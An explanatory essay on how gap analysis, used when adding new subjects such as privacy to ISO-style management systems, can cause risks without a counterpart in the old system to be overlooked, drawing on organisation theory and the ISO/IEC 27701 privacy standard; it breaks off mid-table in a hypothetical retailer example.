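# How adding new risk categories to existing management systems affects which risks are noticed

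## Management systems, gap analysis and risks without a counterpart

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation handles a subject such as quality, workplace safety or information security. Companies, hospitals and public agencies run such systems partly because customers and regulators expect them to, and many pay outside auditors to certify that a system meets a published standard. When a new subject arises, such as privacy, the security of industrial machinery or artificial intelligence, organisations rarely build a separate system for it. Instead, they compare their existing system with what the new subject requires, which is called gap analysis, and add what is missing. This saves a great deal of work, but people who start from the old system may overlook risks that resemble nothing in it.

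Many of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's rules for the committees that write these standards define a management system as the interacting elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives and run the processes to achieve them (ISO, 2021). These elements include structure, roles, responsibilities, planning and operation. ISO adds in a note that one system can cover a single subject or several.

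The same rules require committees to build every standard that sets requirements for a management system on a common structure, with identical clause numbers, clause titles, core text and core definitions. In a draft of the template, ISO (2023) puts "XXX" where the name of the subject belongs and gives energy, road traffic safety, IT security, food safety and quality as examples. A committee may add text that does not contradict or undermine the shared text. While drafting, it keeps the shared text in blue and its own in black, and it must justify any departure from the shared text.

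ISO wants its standards to be compatible so that auditors can check them together and organisations can run a single "integrated" system if they prefer. For example, a software company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management systems, already has a procedure for approving policies, a method for assessing risks, a programme of internal audits, a regular review by senior management and a way of correcting mistakes. When it adopts a second standard with the same clauses under the same numbers, most of those arrangements need an extra agenda item rather than a new procedure. The company's new work is mainly on the black text.

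The saving is in procedure. The shared clauses require a company to assess its risks and act on them, but they don't identify those risks. ISO also lets a committee define "risk" more narrowly for its own subject, so the word can mean different things in two standards with similar clauses.

### How a gap analysis works

ISO's *Integrated management systems*, a practical guide now in its third edition, recommends that organisations adding a second or third standard connect the new requirements to existing processes rather than build parallel systems. An earlier handbook, ISO's *The Integrated Use of Management System Standards* (2018), broke the work into finer steps: put the requirements in order, map them onto the existing system, identify and analyse the gaps, close them, and confirm that they are closed.

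Professional advisers recommend much the same. *ISO/IEC 27701 At-A-Glance*, a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner on the 2019 privacy extension to ISO/IEC 27001, lists a gap assessment of the existing system as the first step for organisations already certified in information security. The second step is a survey of the personal data that the organisation actually collects.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) describes the technique more fully in a short guide to its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a well-protected organisation should achieve. The analyst puts each outcome on its own row of a spreadsheet and records what the organisation does now, how far that achieves the outcome, and a rating. Further columns hold the priority and the goal.

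NIST fills in one row as an illustration. The outcome concerns configuration management, which means controlling how computers are set up and who may change the settings. The imaginary organisation has a written policy, but staff follow it unevenly, and some systems have no approved settings at all. The analyst records the practice as partially implemented, rates it 3 out of 5 and gives it high priority. The goal is to have approved settings for every system before it goes into use, continuous monitoring, and an automatic alert when something changes. The organisation then lists the improvements needed to reach that goal and gives each one an action, a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources. Organisations that want a simpler method can mark each requirement as met, partly met or missing, and assign work accordingly.

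Software can now do some of the matching. In August 2026, NIST (2026) released another guide with examples of AI tools that support this kind of comparison. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes an example in which a tool maps policies, audit findings, vulnerability scans and the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) against the framework's outcomes. Such a tool reduces the reading needed, but it works from the same list of outcomes.

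### Two places where a risk can drop out

The rows of the spreadsheet come from the new standard, so a risk that the standard omits has no row, whether it was overlooked or left to another document. Filling in the other columns carefully will not add the missing row.

NIST provides two ways to catch risks that the list omits. Users may add outcomes to cover risks specific to them, and they may carry out a separate risk assessment at any time and use it to inform any step. But somebody must already have a risk in mind to add an outcome for it, and a risk assessment offers a fresh look only if the people doing it do not take their headings from the existing risk register. In an extended system they easily might, because sharing one method of risk assessment is among the savings that make extension attractive.

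A risk can also be overlooked when it is listed in the mapping table but matched to a control that only partly covers it. NIST found this problem when it compared the 2013 edition of its security control catalogue with ISO/IEC 27001. That edition has been superseded, but the problem can still occur. ISO control A.6.1.1 requires an organisation to define and allocate all information security responsibilities. NIST's control PM-10, on authorising systems for use, has three parts, and only the first is about assigning roles. NIST warned that an organisation that sees the two controls matched in a table might assume that meeting the ISO requirement also meets the NIST one, even though it has not addressed the other two parts. NIST therefore marked every incomplete match with an asterisk.

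NIST's earlier tables paired controls by topic. In its introduction to the new tables, NIST explained that such a pairing shows that two controls cover similar subjects, but not that one achieves what the other does. The new tables use a stricter comparison, but NIST still advised organisations not to assume equivalence from the tables alone.

Although both catalogues deal with information security, 104 of NIST's 240 active controls have no ISO counterpart in the table, and another 27 have only a partial one. Some of the mismatch probably comes from NIST's finer level of detail. An entry of "None" does little harm, since readers can see there is work to do. The partial matches are more worrying, because someone can copy the table into a spreadsheet and lose the asterisks that mark them as partial.

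Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, observe that many mappings link two items without indicating whether they are equivalent, whether one is a prerequisite for the other, or whether they only overlap. One remedy they describe uses set theory to specify whether the two items are equal, one contains the other, they intersect, or they have nothing in common.

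In a gap analysis, then, a requirement should be marked "met" only where the old control equals it or contains all of it. Where the old control covers only part of the requirement, or the two merely overlap, the mark should be "partly met", with a note of what remains. Somebody still has to judge which relation holds, and Scarfone and colleagues point out that specialists may bring their own perspective to that judgement without writing it down. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, also criticises the tables that align AI governance frameworks control by control as incomplete and in places misleading.

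### Five ways to lack a full counterpart

A counterpart is a harm, cause, control or test in the old system that an analyst can match to a new risk. Few risks have no counterpart at all. More often, one part of a risk matches and another does not, and the analyst ticks the risk off as covered because of the part that matches.

A known harm may have a new cause. For example, an office may have guarded against fire for decades with wiring inspections and a smoking ban when staff begin to charge electric bicycles in the corridor. Nobody inspects the batteries that staff bring in each day, but the risk looks covered because fire is already on the register and the office has extinguishers.

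Harm can also come from activity that the organisation has authorised. NIST mentions in its catalogue that a device may collect satellite positioning data for navigation, and that someone may then use the data to track people's movements. For example, a dispatcher at a delivery company could log in with a valid password and look up which drivers stopped at a clinic. Checks designed to keep intruders out would not detect this, because the dispatcher is allowed to use the system.

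NIST's comparison with ISO/IEC 27001 lists no ISO counterpart for the control on sensors and their data. It does loosely link ISO's control on working in secure areas to a supplementary measure that bans devices with sensors from certain rooms. Such a ban keeps out visitors' cameras but doesn't affect what the delivery company does with records from its own vans.

A control for an existing risk can be a threat under a new risk category. For example, a back door that locks automatically helps protect a shop from burglary but can trap people inside during a fire. An analyst who works down a list and asks what the shop has done about its doors will find a recently serviced lock in good order, and may miss the fire risk. This is worse than having a control that only partly covers the new risk, because a stronger lock makes the new risk larger.

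Harm can also occur without any fault. Suppose a pharmacy delivers a patient's usual tablets on schedule, but the hospital has meanwhile prescribed the same drug under another brand name, and the patient takes both. No equipment broke, nobody disobeyed an instruction, and the pharmacy and the hospital can each show that its own procedure worked. An analyst whose method starts with what could fail has no obvious place to record this risk.

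The last case is a test whose result does not hold in use. A bicycle shop tests every pair of brakes on its dry workshop floor, and they pass, but customers also ride in the rain. The shop has a signed record of each test, which is enough to satisfy a general requirement to test. ISO keeps test methods and performance levels for products out of management system standards, so an auditor working from the shared clauses can confirm that the shop tests its brakes and may never ask whether the test covers wet conditions.

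These categories overlap. The dispatcher's search is both an authorised activity and a harm without a fault, since no equipment malfunctions. The overlap matters little when weighing evidence, provided that whoever sorts the risks decides whether each one has a full counterpart before learning who found it.

### A claim that evidence can contradict

Analysts are presumably better at noticing risks that have a counterpart in the existing system than risks that have none. The claim to test is that this gap is larger when they start from the existing system than when they start from a blank page. Showing only that organisations with extended systems miss unfamiliar risks would prove little, because such risks are hard to notice from any starting point, and analysts who start from a blank page may miss them too.

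To measure it, take the percentage of risks with a counterpart that the analysts find and subtract the percentage of risks without one that they find. Do this once for analysts who start from the old system and once for analysts who start fresh. The claim is right if

shortfall (old system) > shortfall (fresh start)

and wrong if the two are equal or the inequality runs the other way.

In a hypothetical example, an independent panel has listed 30 risks at a plant, of which 20 have a counterpart in the plant's existing system and 10 do not. One team looks for risks by extending that system. A second team of similar skill starts fresh, without ever seeing it.

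| Starting point | Found, with a counterpart | Found, without a counterpart | Shortfall | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 50 points | 19 of 30 |
| Fresh analysis | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 points | 20 of 30 |

The starting point accounts for 40 of the 50 points, and the other 10 remain when nobody uses the old system. A manager who looked only at the totals would conclude that the starting point makes almost no difference, while a researcher who studied only the team with the old system would blame that system for all 50 points.

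Those 40 points arise because the old system helped its users find familiar risks (80 per cent against 70) but hindered them with unfamiliar ones (30 per cent against 60). The shortfall can also widen only because users find more familiar risks. If the team with the old system had found 18 of the 20 familiar risks and 6 of the 10 unfamiliar ones, its shortfall would be 30 points against the other team's 10. The claim would still be correct, but both teams would have found the same number of unfamiliar risks. A useful study therefore reports all four counts, and a larger shortfall is a reason for alarm only where the old system's users also find fewer of the unfamiliar risks.

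Counts this small would not support a conclusion in practice. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as three against six more than a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. A convincing experiment needs many teams, randomly assigned to their starting points and given the same time. It also needs a list of risks from people who used neither starting point, because risks that both groups overlook would otherwise not be counted.

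### Missed risks and accepted risks

A missed risk is one that nobody in the organisation recorded. Suppose an office's safety officer recorded that bicycle batteries could catch fire, but the managers decided against a ban because it would be unpopular. A later fire would result from an accepted risk, although it would look the same as a fire that nobody had foreseen.

The remedies are different, though. Giving the safety officer more authority might have changed what happened in April, but a better method of searching for risks would not have. Organisations make such decisions routinely, and the process that NIST describes allows for them. When a risk exceeds what an organisation has declared tolerable, the organisation may revise its plans or change what it declares tolerable.

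When an analyst wrongly marks a requirement "met" in a gap analysis, the remaining danger counts as a missed risk, because the organisation recorded the requirement as satisfied and nobody recorded the danger.

To sort real cases, investigators need documents from before the event, such as risk registers, minutes, audit reports and e-mails. A register with no entry is fairly weak evidence about what people knew, because they may have mentioned a danger only aloud or avoided writing down something a court might later read. The risk still counts as missed because nobody recorded it, although interviews with the people involved may give a quite different account of why. An entry that predates the harm is much stronger evidence, and it rules the case out as an example of a missed risk, however badly the organisation behaved afterwards.

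## What organisation theory predicts

Organisation researchers have long asked why capable people overlook things that outsiders can see. Applying their theories to gap analysis takes some interpretation, because they were not writing about it. Using one invented case makes the theories easier to compare.

Suppose a furniture factory has run a quality management system for fifteen years. Its staff log defects, returns and customer complaints, and they know a lot about how varnish behaves. The factory now adds environmental management to the same system. One new risk is that solvent evaporates from the drying varnish and drifts through a roof vent over nearby houses, even when the furniture has no defects and no machine has failed.

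### Knowledge that turns into habit

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, asked why established manufacturers often lose their lead after a seemingly small change in a product. They distinguish between knowledge of a product's components, such as the motor and blade of a room fan, and knowledge of how the components work together, which they call architectural. A company that makes large ceiling fans already knows the parts of a small portable fan, but those parts affect one another differently in the smaller device.

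Once an industry settles on a design, engineers go on improving the parts but stop asking how they fit together. They keep what they know about the fit in their habits. At a company that makes fans, for example, the motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts interact, and the meeting serves as a communication channel. The controls designers need to know the motor's torque but hardly anything about its materials, so they learn to ignore news about materials, a habit that acts as an information filter. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and the housing, because that has worked before. People follow these habits without thinking, which saves time but also means they keep them when the links between the parts change.

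The evidence comes from a two-year study of companies that make photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print circuits. Henderson and Clark collected costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They wrote histories of the companies and asked the interviewees to correct them. The industry had been through four architectural changes, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

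Kasper Instruments is their main example. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer. Contact could damage the mask, so the next generation of machines left a small gap between the two. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that set the gap hardly affected the result, because it only separated mask and wafer while the machine lined them up. In the new machines, it had to keep the gap exact and level during the exposure. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and treated the new machine as a routine addition to its range.

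When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a better machine, a team at Kasper assessed it against the criteria they used for their own and called it "merely a copy". They had overlooked Canon's redesigned gap mechanism because they did not think it was important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

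A gap analysis can go wrong in a similar way. Kasper's team compared something new with a list drawn from something old and concluded that they already had it. At the furniture factory, staff who hear that the neighbours can smell varnish might check for a bad batch, because an odd smell has meant that before.

Henderson and Clark also argue that change that looks familiar is more dangerous than radical change, which people recognise quickly because their old knowledge clearly no longer applies. Aircraft makers, for example, understood that they would have to learn about jet engines, but they did not foresee how the engines would change the way the rest of the plane behaved. Applied to risk, this means that a new risk with a partial counterpart in the old system may be more likely to be missed than one with no counterpart.

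The study has limits as a guide to risk management. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to explain, and they acknowledge that Kasper also had manufacturing problems and a rapid turnover of top managers. They measured market share, not what people noticed. The newcomers in their comparison were also unusually successful because they took over the industry, so their record doesn't tell us how a typical newcomer would have done.

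### Agendas and audits

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) starts from the fact that people can attend to only a few issues at a time, and that what they do depends on which ones. Which issues they attend to depends on their situation, which the organisation's rules, resources and job structure largely determine. A committee meeting in a manufacturing plant, for instance, will probably think of production problems more readily than one meeting in a restaurant. The agenda and the time available narrow its attention further.

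When decision-makers face something new, they look for analogies with past situations and tend to favour solutions the organisation already has. In the factory, environmental management might become the ninth item on the agenda of the monthly quality meeting. Quality staff attend that meeting and review counts of faulty tables. They may never discuss the roof vent, even if they all do their jobs conscientiously.

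Ocasio takes his evidence from other people's studies. The most direct evidence comes from field experiments in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues watched whether people dropped litter in parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where there was a single piece of litter, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. This is good evidence that small features of a setting change what individuals attend to and do, but much weaker evidence about how committees use risk registers.

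Ocasio's model can explain both why firms adapt and why they fail to. He counts this as a strength, but it is a weakness here because neither outcome could refute the model. A narrower prediction is easier to test. If an organisation changes the agenda, the venue or the people in the room, different risks should come up, even if nobody has learned anything new.

Michael Power, who studies accounting, has argued that auditing favours what auditors are able to check. An auditor can easily confirm that a factory has a waste procedure, that a manager signed it and that staff attended the training, but will find it much harder to confirm that anyone has thought carefully about everything that leaves the building. If Power is right, a company that wants a certificate will put its effort into risks that generate records. The same would apply to a new environmental system if the company wanted it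 certified, so this argument alone gives no reason to prefer a new system to extending an existing one.

### Things that fit no category

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems, from medical diagnoses to racial categories under apartheid. They argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They regard this as unavoidable, so they treat it as something to watch rather than a mistake to correct. Most schemes also need what Bowker and Star call "garbage categories", for items that fit nowhere else.

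In a later essay, *Residual Categories*, Leigh Star (2010) argues that people use boxes such as "none of the above" to set things aside while they concentrate on their main problems, and that they seldom examine what is inside. She cites the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 groups labelled "not elsewhere classified". Statisticians put an occupation in one of these groups when too few people hold it. Star observes that this rule would put the prime minister in a residual group, and that a similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of bubonic plague in one.

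Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. One of the first names for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not match that description, such as blood transfusion recipients, remained unexplained cases outside the categories for several years. The label may well have slowed recognition, but Star also describes stigma and political conflict over the same period, so it is unclear from this case how much of the delay the label caused.

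At the furniture factory, the incident form might have boxes for wood, finish, fittings, packaging and "other". A worker who reports fumes ticks "other", which also holds unrelated reports, such as one about a broken vending machine. The risk has been recorded, but if nobody reads those entries, the effect is much the same as missing it. Without an "other" box, the worker might not file a report at all. Researchers could test this prediction by checking in real records whether, after an organisation extends its system, reports about the new subject pile up in the leftover categories and managers review them less often than other reports.

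### Warnings before disasters

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) analysed public inquiries into three major disasters. Each had developed over years, during what he called an incubation period. In that time, events that contradicted accepted beliefs about hazards accumulated, but people did not notice or misunderstood them. Rigid beliefs inside the institutions were one common cause. Staff also dismissed complaints from outsiders, and some were distracted by a "decoy", a problem that absorbed their attention and hid a larger one.

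In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), quoted at length in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, Turner suggested that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by getting their decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of things. He added that powerful groups can decide which hazards count. Both points apply to the factory. A campaign to reduce drips and bubbles in the varnish could act as a decoy by giving everyone the impression that the varnish problem was already being dealt with. The people who handle complaints may have no procedure for calls from neighbours, because neighbours are not customers.

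The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that inquiries of this kind examine systems that failed but leave out similar systems that did not. Rigid beliefs and ignored complaints may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. Some of the causes on Turner's list, such as breaking regulations and playing down a growing danger, may also involve risks that people accepted rather than missed.

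*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to challenge the assumption that technological failures are always foreseeable in principle. If Downer is right, people will miss some risks whether or not they start from an existing system, and it would be unfair to blame the existing system for those.

### The case for building on what exists

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) make a serious counterargument in *Absorptive Capacity*. They hold that a firm's ability to recognise valuable new information, absorb it and use it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They begin with individuals, who remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, and so learn most easily when new material is related to what they know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students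 for whom LISP was their first programming language.

On this view, people recognise that something matters because of what they already know. The chemist in the factory's quality laboratory knows how much solvent the varnish contains and how fast it evaporates, because drying time affects the finish. She may well wonder where the vapour goes sooner than a new environmental officer who starts without that knowledge.

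Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory by looking at firms' research spending. They reasoned that research produces discoveries and also maintains a firm's ability to understand those made elsewhere. If firms value that second benefit, they should spend more on research in fields where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because nobody has tailored it to a company's needs.

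The sample covered 1,719 business units at 318 American firms between 1975 and 1977, and a separate survey had asked laboratory managers to rate the relevance of different sciences on a seven-point scale. In one version of the analysis, each extra point for a basic science was associated with an increase in research spending of about 0.19 per cent of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with a decrease of 0.08 per cent. The difference was statistically significant under all three methods.

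The result fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because it covers how firms spent money, not what they recognised or overlooked. Cohen and Levinthal also could not measure how hard the learning was, so they inferred it from the type of science.

Cohen and Levinthal concede that learning is harder in unfamiliar fields. A firm that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field may not understand the signs that the field has become important, and so may never invest in it, which they call "lockout". They also warn that a group whose members all share one specialised language communicates well internally but may have trouble taking in ideas from outside. They therefore recommend a mixture of backgrounds, which makes new information more likely to connect with something someone already knows.

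An existing system also already has a budget, a manager who can call a meeting, and weekly incident reports, all of which a new programme has to obtain. Some of these matter more for dealing with a risk than for noticing it, since money to fit a filter is no use until somebody thinks of the vent. But access to the shop floor and to years of incident reports should help with noticing too. Even Henderson and Clark accept that building new channels is expensive and causes friction, and that newcomers also have to learn how the parts fit together.

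### Where the predictions differ

The table applies the two sides of the argument to three environmental risks at the furniture factory.

| Risk | If old habits get in the way | If related knowledge helps |
|---|---|---|
| Close counterpart: a leaking varnish drum, which also spoils stock | Quality staff find it sooner than newcomers | Quality staff find it sooner than newcomers |
| Partial counterpart: solvent leaving through the vent | Quality staff assume they have varnish under control and miss it more often | Quality staff understand the material and find it more often |
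| No counterpart: floodlights in the yard that disturb bats | Quality staff miss it more often, or it ends up under "other" | Quality staff do about as well as newcomers |

Both sides agree about the drum. They disagree most about the vent, where the chemist's knowledge would help staff notice the risk but the factory's habits would hinder them. The theorists who expect habits to get in the way disagree among themselves about the bats. Star's argument suggests that the risk will go unnoticed among the things that fit no category, while Henderson and Clark's suggests that staff will at least realise they know nothing about bats and ask someone who does.

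Both sides expect a larger shortfall among people who start from the old system, so only the number of unfamiliar risks found can settle the dispute. If those people find fewer of these risks than a team that starts fresh, that would support Turner and Star, while finding as many or more would support Cohen and Levinthal.

Companies that have added environmental or safety standards to a quality system are a natural group to study. Simply comparing them with companies that built separate systems could mislead, because the two groups probably differ in size, money and enthusiasm. Counting certificates or written procedures would not help, since they omit risks that nobody thought of.

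Both sides may also be right, because they are mostly describing different things. The knowledge that helps is in people's heads, while many of the habits that hinder are built into agendas, forms and registers. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving half of a group of experienced quality staff, and half of a group of newcomers, the old risk register and everyone else a blank page. If the experienced staff with the blank page found the most unfamiliar risks, a company could keep the same people and hold back the register until they had made their own list.

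## How privacy was written into information security standards

ISO and IEC first published requirements for managing privacy in 2019, as an extension to their information security standard, and rewrote them as a standalone standard in 2025. Comparing the texts shows which privacy risks a company would find listed when it checked its security system against the new requirements, and which it would have to identify itself. The comparison cannot show which risks any company noticed.

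### What security protects and what the GDPR adds

Information security protects three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can see it, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. *ISO/IEC 27701:2025*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes preserving these properties as the aim of ISO/IEC 27001. A hospital loses confidentiality when a thief copies its patient files, integrity when a software fault scrambles the recorded doses, and availability when an attacker locks staff out of the system.

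The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including things it does deliberately and competently. A "controller" is an organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", such as a payroll firm, handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 5 sets out six principles and a seventh, accountability, which makes the controller responsible for following the other six and proving that it does.

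| Principle in Article 5 | What the controller must do | Counterpart in security |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against unauthorised or unlawful use, loss and damage | Close |
| Accountability | Follow the other principles and be able to prove it | Partial: security managers keep records and run audits, but about security |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Partial: security controls prevent tampering but not honest mistakes |
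| Storage limitation | Keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires | Partial: security staff know how to destroy data safely, but not when they should |
| Data minimisation | Limit data to what the purpose requires | Partial: a smaller database gives a thief less to steal |
| Purpose limitation | Avoid using data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection | None |
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal basis, treat people fairly and tell them what happens to their data | None |

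Some of these judgements are debatable, such as whether the accuracy principle has a close counterpart in information security. Integrity includes accuracy by definition, but in practice integrity controls mostly stop people from changing records without permission. If a clerk enters the wrong blood group, for example, the backups will preserve the mistake.

The lack of a counterpart for purpose limitation also affects other principles, because an organisation cannot decide how much data it needs, or how long to keep it, until it has settled what the data are for.

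*Privacy Information Management System per ISO/IEC 27701* (2023), a European standard that adapts the privacy extension to the GDPR, lists all 114 controls from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. One of them concerns the "privacy and protection of personally identifiable information", ISO's term for personal data. It belongs to a group of controls on complying with laws and contracts, so this one control covers the whole of the GDPR. A company with a privacy policy and good legal advice could mark it "met" without considering the seven principles separately.

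### The 2019 extension

ISO/IEC's *Security techniques* (2019), better known as ISO/IEC 27701, defined a privacy information management system as an "information security management system which addresses the protection of privacy". An organisation that adopted the standard also had to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001.

Much of the extension consists of replacing "information security" in ISO 27001 with "information security and privacy", according to *ISO 27001 vs. ISO 27701 Matrix* (2021), a clause-by-clause comparison by the consultancy Advisera. Of the seven clauses that contain requirements, only those on planning and the organisation's context gained text specific to privacy. The clauses on leadership, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement gained none. Advisera therefore suggests that one policy document, one training plan and one auditor can cover both subjects.

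Substitution works well enough for shared procedures such as the management review, but less well where the old words have a familiar meaning. One objective in the European version, for example, is to ensure "the security and privacy of teleworking". A security manager knows that secure teleworking involves locked screens and encrypted laptops, and may assume that the same measures protect privacy. Many software developers already understand privacy mainly as data security.

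Besides substituting words, the drafters added 31 controls for controllers and 18 for processors. A controller has to identify and document its purposes, find a lawful basis for each use, decide when it needs consent, and keep a record of that consent. It must give people ways to withdraw consent, object, obtain a copy of their data, and have mistakes corrected or data erased. Other controls limit what it collects and how it uses the data, and deal with automated decisions. The controls for processors include rules on using a customer's data for advertising, responding to an instruction that breaks the law, and disclosing subcontractors.

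Both principles without a security counterpart therefore have their own rows. *ISO 27701, an international standard addressing personal data protection* (2020), published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, whose experts helped to draft the standard, lists purpose, legal basis and consent first among the specific measures for personal data. An organisation that works through the list conscientiously will have to consider its purposes even if it began with security. The extended standard still covers the unfamiliar parts of privacy, at least on paper.

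The risk assessment is easier to get wrong. Advisera explains that an organisation must assess risks from using personal data as well as risks to information security, and consider the consequences for both the people concerned and itself. CNIL describes this as unified risk management. To save time, a hospital team might keep its existing list of causes, such as theft, malware and lost laptops, and add a column for harm to individuals. Its register would then show that a stolen laptop could embarrass patients, but would have no entry for harm the hospital causes by using their records as it intended. That register would fall short of what ISO/IEC required, but a busy reviewer might accept it because it has the new column.

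### The 2025 edition

ISO and IEC published the second edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2025), in October 2025. According to its foreword, the main change is that the document was rewritten as a stand-alone management system standard. ISO (2025) lists the 2019 edition as withdrawn.

The clause titled "Information security risk assessment" is now titled "Privacy risk assessment", and the policy clause now concerns a privacy policy. Security is covered in an annex. The final draft of the 2025 edition contains guidance on 29 security controls, including logging, backups and cryptography, and keeps the same numbers of controls for controllers and processors.

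Alan Shipman was project editor of the 2019 edition, according to Everand's *Alan Shipman*. He and two colleagues from the British standards body BSI, Lucy Best and Jessie Sahota, wrote in the newsletter of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), the joint committee responsible for the standard, that organisations would find the new edition easier to adopt and to certify independently. They added that separate certification "reduces dependency and cost". ANSI also expects the new edition to be accessible to more organisations.

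None of these accounts gives overlooked privacy risks as a reason for the change. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27701:2025 and the shift to flexible privacy management* comes closest. It says organisations often treated privacy as "an additional layer rather than a strategic priority" because privacy management depended on a security system. This is a claim about priorities rather than overlooked risks, and BSI, which sells training and certification for the new edition, gives no figures to support it.

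Reports from a drafting meeting in Manchester in April 2024 suggest that the privacy standard's content was hardly open to discussion. In *Report to BIS LITD17 on SC27 meeting held in April 2024*, the Indian delegate Poosarla (2024) wrote that the group rejected most comments, including those from other countries, and that the editor had decided against technical changes because the only objective was to separate the document from ISO/IEC 27001. Kushwaha (2024), another member of the delegation, gave a slightly different reason in *Delegation Report*, writing that the group wanted only to incorporate the latest revisions of the two security standards. Both delegates had just had their own comments rejected, which may have coloured their accounts, but BSI's *Reimagining data privacy compliance with BS EN ISO/IEC 27701:2025* also describes the existing privacy requirements as reorganised, with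 the same intent.

A privacy risk that had no row in the 2019 edition therefore probably has none in the 2025 edition. The starting point has changed, however, so researchers could compare companies that adopted the 2019 edition on top of a security system with companies that adopt the 2025 edition without one. Both groups work from nearly the same list of privacy controls. Researchers would have to exclude companies that move from one edition to the other, because those companies will bring their old risk registers with them. They would also have to allow for companies that still combine security and privacy. ISO/IEC designed the new edition so that organisations can integrate it with ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO sells the two standards in one package.

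### Problems without an intruder

Security specialists usually describe a risk as a threat that exploits a weakness, such as a burglar who climbs through an unlocked window. In *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (2017), NIST argued that this description leaves out many privacy problems, because they arise from processing the organisation has authorised. One of its examples is the smart electricity meter. Detailed readings can reveal what people do at home and when, and residents may object to this even if nobody outside the utility sees the data.

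NIST therefore replaced the threat with what it calls a problematic data action. A data action is anything a system does with personal information, such as collecting, generating, combining, sharing or deleting it. The action is problematic if it could harm the people concerned. An analyst estimates the risk from how likely an action is to cause a problem and how serious the problem would be. The theft of a file still counts, since poor security is one type of problematic action, but so does revealing something about a person that they did not expect anyone to learn.

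NIST also proposed three engineering objectives for privacy, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Predictability means people can make reliable assumptions about what a system does with their data. Manageability means an organisation can change, delete or selectively disclose particular pieces of data. Disassociability means a system can do its job without linking data to a person or device more than it needs to. For example, a car park could check whether a permit is valid without recording whose it is.

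NIST acknowledged that an organisation may not be able to assess directly how severely a privacy problem harms individuals. It suggested using the effects on the organisation, such as damage to its reputation, as a substitute. This is practical, but it makes a harm look small if the people who suffer it are unlikely to find out or complain.

In *A Privacy Threat Analysis Framework*, Deng, Wuyts and colleagues (2011) at KU Leuven in Belgium modelled a method called LINDDUN on STRIDE, Microsoft's list of security threats. Analysts draw a diagram of how data move through a system, then check each part of it for seven types of threat. The types, whose initials form the name, are currently linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance.

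Data disclosure has an obvious counterpart in security, although the current version also covers collecting or sharing more data than necessary. Most of the other categories have no such counterpart. Linking means connecting pieces of data about the same person or group, which can be revealing even without a name. Detecting means learning something from the existence of a record. For example, someone who cannot open a patient's file at an addiction clinic may still find out that the file exists. Unawareness and unintervenability concern people who do not know what happens to their data or cannot influence it.

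Non-repudiation is the most awkward category for anyone who starts from security. It means that a person cannot credibly deny having done something, and security engineers usually work hard to achieve it. A bank, for example, wants proof that a customer ordered a transfer. In LINDDUN the same property is a threat, because a voter or a whistleblower may need to be able to deny what they did. As with the self-locking shop door, an analyst who matches the two systems' "non-repudiation" entries by name would mistake a threat for a protection.

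### A retailer that predicts pregnancy

A hypothetical pharmacy chain certified to ISO/IEC 27001 keeps purchase records for its loyalty scheme so that it can award points and handle refunds. Its marketing analysts notice that customers who switch to unscented lotion and start buying certain supplements often buy nappies months later. They calculate a pregnancy score for every cardholder and post coupons for baby clothes to those with the highest scores, including a woman who has not told the people she lives with that she is pregnant.

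The shops are invented, but the American retailer Target used the same technique. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), by the journalist Charles Duhigg, describes how Target used about 25 products to predict pregnancy. Duhigg also reported that Target's staff realised customers might be uneasy and began to mix the baby coupons with unrelated ones. Target is therefore a poor example of a missed risk, because its staff had seen the problem. The invented retailer serves the narrower purpose of illustrating what a gap analysis would have shown.

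Suppose the retailer now extends its security system to privacy. The table shows six of the rows as a hurried analyst might fill them in.

| Row | What the retailer does | Likely mark | What the mark leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Lets only approved staff open purchase records | Met | The marketing analysts are approved staff |
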